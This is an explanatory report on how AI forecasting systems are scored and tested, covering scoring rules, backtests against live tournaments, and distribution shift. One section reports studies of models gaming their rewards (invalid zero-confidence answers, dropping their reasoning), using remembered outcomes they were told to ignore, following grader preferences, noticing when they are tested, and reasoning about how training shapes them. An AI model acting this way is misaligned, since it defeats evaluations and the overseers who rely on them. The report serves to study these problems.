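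A system with a negative edge can still be useful. Suppose a market is typically off by 10 points and a model by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The model is less accurate than the market, but a weighted average that gives the market 80% of the weight is off by only about 9 points. So a tester can also check whether combining the model's forecast with the market's improves on the market's alone. The comparison also needs an outside crowd, because if the crowd is the other entrants, a developer can gain by entering several bad forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen make this point about human contestants with puppet accounts.

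### Good calibration without useful forecasts

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which calibration ranks two forecasters in the wrong order. A test asks, for each of a hundred eligible cardinals, whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. The other gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
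|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 10% for five favourites, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

The uninformative forecaster is perfectly calibrated because one of its hundred 1% forecasts came true. The better forecaster looks miscalibrated because one of its five 10% forecasts came true, a rate of 20%. Both proper scores still rank the better forecaster first.

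The Brier score has a different weakness, which is that it gives little weight to skill on rare events. Suppose half the questions have a 50% chance of yes and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on all the even questions averages 0.125. Another that gives 5% on all the rare events but improves its score on the even questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together. If a system leads on all of them, they would also check its information advantage, for example by measuring its profits on a market.

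### When the recorded answer is wrong

Some questions resolve incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1% to 5% in earlier work that used an AI search tool to resolve generated questions. If the recorded answer is wrong with probability e, a question with true probability p has a recorded yes with probability

e + (1 − 2e)p,

and a proper scoring rule rewards forecasting that number instead of p. With 2% of answers wrong, a forecaster that correctly believes an event has a 0.1% chance does better by reporting 2.1%. This hardly changes its expected Brier score, which improves from 0.0209 to 0.0205. But its expected logarithmic loss falls from 0.146 to 0.102, because each confident forecast that meets a wrong answer costs so much.

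Paleka and colleagues analyse a simpler adjustment, in which a forecaster reports its true probabilities but never goes below a fixed floor or above a matching ceiling. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and 2% of answers are wrong, the best floor is 3.8% and the best ceiling is 96.2%. These limits improve the average logarithmic loss by less than 0.001, so the distortion matters mainly for tests with many near-certain questions. A tester who rechecks answers should choose which ones before seeing the forecasts. A tester who rechecked only the questions on which a favoured model did badly would correct the errors that hurt that model and leave those that helped it.

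### Do models game their tests?

Some models have learned to collect a reward without doing the task. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to guess which of five options a random process would choose next and to state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a right answer plus a score for the stated confidence. With a logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero.

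Giving an invalid answer was the best strategy under the logarithmic reward. An honest guess with probability p of being right earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is negative unless p is above about 65%, while an invalid answer earns zero. With the Brier score, an honest guess earns p² on average, which is always above zero, and the model kept guessing and got 34.4% right. The model didn't collapse under the logarithmic reward when Damani and colleagues trained it on realistic reading questions.

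*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes another shortcut. A model was trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Its explanations first became very long, and its rewards fell. Its answers then shrank to nine tokens with no reasoning, and its rewards returned to their earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking. The result shows that the model didn't need to write out its reasoning to earn the reward, but not that it was trying to deceive anyone.

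Li and colleagues found that models told to ignore later events still benefit from remembering them. Some models mention those events in their reasoning. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3.5-27B, which was told to answer as of 9 April 2024. The question was whether Tesla would reveal its robotaxi before 9 August. The model gave sensible reasons for expecting a delay, then added that the event took place in October and that this fitted its answer.

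Chi and colleagues therefore grade a forecaster's evidence and reasoning as well as its answer. After a question resolves, an agent identifies the events that mattered most, and the grader checks whether the forecaster had named them. Using search and a causal diagram, models answered 64.4% of questions correctly but named only 9.8% of those events under a strict matching rule. Models named more of the events when their forecasts were correct, so the measure can help expose lucky guesses. It is less useful for detecting remembered answers, because a model that remembers the outcome can probably also name the events that led to it.

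The clearest evidence that models try to satisfy the grader comes from coding and honesty tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded one coding style and the developer wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, each copy will write in the style its grader rewards. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and found that the models followed the grader's preference more as training went on. In the late version, whether the model broke a promise not to use a restricted tool also depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded.

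*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that during the same kind of training, the rate at which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero in tests of ability, although broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased there too. In everyday use, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of sampled coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

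*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might change it through training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They fear that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and pursue those goals afterwards, but they did not observe this.

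A forecaster might likewise recognise a backtest and answer from memory while writing a plausible forecast, or make bold forecasts because it expects developers to keep only the top scorer. It might also forecast honestly on settled questions but differently on open ones, where its forecasts can influence events. So far these are only concerns. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet consistently on one hidden event, since their answers to related questions often contradict each other. Højmark and colleagues' method could test directly for this kind of gambling. A tester could train one copy of a forecaster to believe that its developer keeps only the top scorer, and another to believe that the developer rewards the average score, then check whether the first copy makes bolder forecasts.

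## Does skill on settled questions carry over to open ones?

Developers test forecasters on settled questions to learn how they will do on open ones. AI forecasters now do about as well as professionals in live tournaments. It is much less clear whether good scores on settled questions predict that success, because few researchers have tested the same systems on both settled and open questions. The tournaments also cover a fairly narrow range of questions, and AI forecasters have done worse on some kinds that they leave out.

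### Live results in 2026

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI forecasting programs ("bots") and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then compares the combined forecasts of the ten bots that did best on other questions with the combined forecasts of the professionals.

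On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals, respectively, gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
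| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

If the professionals typically gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave about 57%, and −0.26 means they gave 69.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, which means two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time.

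A real lead of several points for either team would still fit the data, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The table's last interval is based on that margin. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named AI system to rank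 above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

The institute added that the results are more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than beating them. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it says the statistical adjustment it uses to compare them with newer systems grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round for fall 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams do better.

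A more serious problem is that the forecasters see the market price. As of 11 August 2026, 442 ForecastBench entrants had scored worse on market questions than the price they were given, according to *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026). None had beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants. Without that correction, about 25 of 500 forecasters exactly as good as the price would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% level. Cassi's entry and the superforecasters' median both came close to beating the price, so they may have scored about the same on these questions only because neither could add much to it.

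In the Summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters, but had argued a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

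### The same systems in backtests and live

Earlier claims that AI had caught up with people mostly came from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of eleven Metaculus analyses, gives the example of a system by Long Phan and colleagues that had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. But the system beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its probabilities that the crowd's forecasts did not receive, and the result did not hold up on a different set of questions.

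In a backtest on ForecastBench, the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored about the same as superforecasters overall. On market questions it beat the market price, with a Brier score of 0.0753 against 0.0965 (lower is better). By Dominus's count, no entrant in the live contest had clearly beaten the price. Leaks may explain part of the difference between the backtest and the live contest, since the system's developers found later information in 1.65% of its search results. The questions also differed. In a live trial on 64 markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.1002, but its developers said the sample was too small to distinguish it from the market consensus.

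Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinForesight*, made a more direct comparison using questions about Chinese, US and Hong Kong companies. They asked about share prices, the ranking of companies by return, the market's reaction to events, and unpublished financial results. They compared forecasts from three periods:

- before the model's knowledge cutoff, when it could have memorised the outcomes;
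- after the cutoff, on outcomes that were already known when they ran the test;
- live, on outcomes that nobody knew yet.

Scores were higher before the cutoff than after it in most comparisons. Liu and colleagues also varied the search tools, from unrestricted search to date limits plus a second model that rejected anything doubtful. Stricter controls brought the post-cutoff backtest scores closer to the live ones, so leaked search results probably caused part of the gap. But even when the average gap is small, a backtest might not pick the system that does best live.

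A backtest and a live test can also give different results because they cover different periods. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a way to separate the two causes. They backtested 32 AI trading methods on cryptocurrency prices from 2025. They then tested the better methods of each type by paper trading, which uses simulated money on a real exchange, from 4 June to 21 September 2026. They also backtested these methods on the same period. The table shows five of them. The first three predict returns from past prices and trading volumes, and the other two use language models.

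| Method | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, summer 2026 | Paper trading, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATs | +71.7% | −15.9% | −8.8% |
| TCN | +62.9% | −35.2% | −33.2% |
| XGBoost | +41.9% | +34.0% | +27.5% |
| FinGPT | −15.2% | +20.0% | +16.9% |
| Qwen | −68.6% | +11.4% | +37.8% |
| Buying and holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | +30.4% | +30.4% |

Across the 14 methods with results in all three columns, the rank correlation with paper trading is 0.96 for the summer backtest and −0.48 for the 2025 backtest. Backtesting therefore ranked the methods well for the period it covered but misleadingly for the next, when the market rose instead of falling. Yu and colleagues chose the methods for paper trading by their 2025 results, so some decline was likely anyway. The comparison also rests on one summer in one very volatile market, and trading profits measure something different from the accuracy of probabilities.

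Chai and colleagues' small comparison, in which filtered backtests agreed well with live scores, is more encouraging. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Turtel and colleagues' model, trained on past news, later came first in the sports section of ProphetArena, a live contest. It also reports that Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 by rewarding agreement with the site's human forecasters. The new prompt beat the old one in that test, but in a live tournament in the fall of 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question against the old prompt's 4.71, over about 350 questions. That difference could be luck, but the new prompt clearly did not bring the gain that the test had suggested.

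No published study appears to have tested a large group of general forecasting systems in both a well-controlled backtest and a live tournament on similar questions. Such a study would also show whether backtesting helps developers. Its value to them is unproven, since many bot makers do well in Metaculus tournaments without backtesting.

Better calibration seems to carry over to other settled questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training on OpenForesight's news questions improved calibration on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). The trained model also had the highest accuracy on 86 FutureX questions that its developers had not used for training. A model that learns how often its guesses are right can apply that to many subjects. But all of these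 questions had answers before the researchers asked them, so the results are not evidence about live forecasts.

### Topics, horizons and base rates

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the questions in a test and those the forecaster later faces. A difference in topic is the easiest kind to see. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's original question bank came from ACLED, a database of armed conflicts. These questions followed a few templates, such as whether the number of conflict events in some region would increase. The bank had only 335 questions on politics and 98 on energy and the environment.

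This mix did not directly affect the scores, because ForecastBench draws half of each test's questions from datasets and half from markets. But the institute says language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which mostly require looking up data and working out how often something has happened before.

Prediction markets have their own bias towards subjects that their users enjoy betting on. About half of the 914 Polymarket questions in the bank were about sports, and Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day. Good Judgment argues that its clients need forecasts on new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which little data exists.

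Whether an AI forecaster beats the market can depend on which questions it is tested on. The system in *AIA Forecaster* beat the market price on ForecastBench's market questions, but did worse than the market on a harder set, MarketLiquid, scoring 0.1258 against 0.1106 (lower is better). Combining its forecasts with the price still beat either alone on that set.

Most of the evidence also concerns short horizons. The questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved between January and May 2026. Cassi's top ForecastBench entry has the date 10 May 2026 in its name, so by mid-July it could have been scored on actual outcomes only about two months ahead. Backtests of current models are similarly limited to horizons of a few months.

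A method that works over a month can fail over years. Suppose a situation has a 2% chance of changing each month. A forecaster who always gives a 0% chance of change has an expected Brier score of 0.02 on one-month questions. Over five years, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, and the same forecaster's expected score is 0.70. A one-month test would reward always predicting no change and would not show how poorly this works over five years.

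Questions that come from later news also differ from live ones in how often the answer is yes, because reporters mostly write about things that happened. Suppose half the answers in a test are yes, but only 17% are yes on live questions. In the test, a forecaster learns that a certain kind of evidence means an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. On the live questions, the same evidence gives odds of 4 × (17/83), or about 0.82 to 1, which is a 45% chance, so a forecast of 80% would be much too confident. A developer who knows the live rate can correct for this, but often nobody knows it in advance.

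A model's knowledge also goes out of date after its training ends. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites results from Daily Oracle in which accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions over four years. Giving the models recent articles reduced the loss but did not remove it. Daily Oracle's questions often contain clues to their answers, so the exact figures are doubtful, but a decline makes sense. A backtest on events just after the knowledge cutoff may therefore overstate how accurate the model will be if people use it a year later.

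### Many questions, few independent outcomes

A backtest covering three months may include a thousand questions, but their outcomes all depend on events in the same three months. One ceasefire could settle hundreds of conflict questions, and Paleka and colleagues note that an event like the Covid-19 pandemic affects almost every subject.

A standard formula shows how much evidence this leaves. Take the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question, and let ρ be the average correlation between these differences. Then n questions provide as much evidence as

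n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Questions in the test | Independent equivalent if ρ = 0.01 | Independent equivalent if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 |

With a correlation (ρ) between questions of even 0.05, a test can't provide more evidence than 20 independent questions would, however many questions the tester adds. Covering more periods helps much more than adding questions from the same period. If ρ is 0.05 within each period and zero between periods, 200 questions from each of five periods provide as much evidence as about 91 independent questions, compared with about 20 for 1,000 questions from one period.

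Correlation between questions also widens the margin of error in live tournaments. The spring FutureEval comparison used 99 questions, and its margin of error of 3.6 points assumes they are independent. With a correlation of 0.01, the margin would be about 5.1 points. The true correlation is unknown but should be low, because Metaculus spread its questions over many subjects. A tester can estimate it by checking whether the difference between two forecasters' scores tends to go the same way on related questions.

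### Conditional forecasts

Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the next election. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems were better or worse than an average smart person, but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new benchmark.

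Settled questions provide limited practice at conditional forecasting. If the opposition loses an election, nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened if it had won. If a typical condition has a 20% chance of coming true, a tester who writes 100 conditional questions can expect to score only about 20 of them.

Even questions that resolve may mislead someone who wants to know what a decision would cause. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad at the time of an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, the next year's economy is bad 70% of the time after a bad year and 20% of the time after a good one.

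| Winner | Chance that the economy was already bad | Chance of a bad economy next year |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 67% | 53% |
| Government | 25% | 33% |

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts of 53% and 33%, and both are correct. But a voter who reads them may conclude that the opposition would damage the economy, when in this example the winner has no effect on it. For the same starting economy, the chances are identical whoever wins (70% or 20%, depending on that economy).

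A forecaster can do this for more factors, but ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. An AI system can work through far more combinations than a human team can. At least one company already tries something similar, but Alexander found no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters. Simulated worlds such as Freeciv are one way to check the method's answers.

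### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have repeatedly been wrong about AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Alexander. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

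One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. It does favour forecasters who expected faster progress, because someone who gave the result a 40% chance considered it eight times as likely. Stronger evidence comes from Alexander's report that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts don't agree that there is a problem. If AI improves faster than people expect, many forecasts fail together, so a long list of failures may come from one mistake about the overall pace.

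Habits that work well on other subjects may make this mistake more likely. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. That advice probably improves scores on most questions. On a subject that changes quickly it makes forecasts worse, but this would barely affect the score on a backtest with few questions on that subject. A developer could train a model on recent AI milestones to correct the bias, but that would help only while progress kept exceeding expectations.
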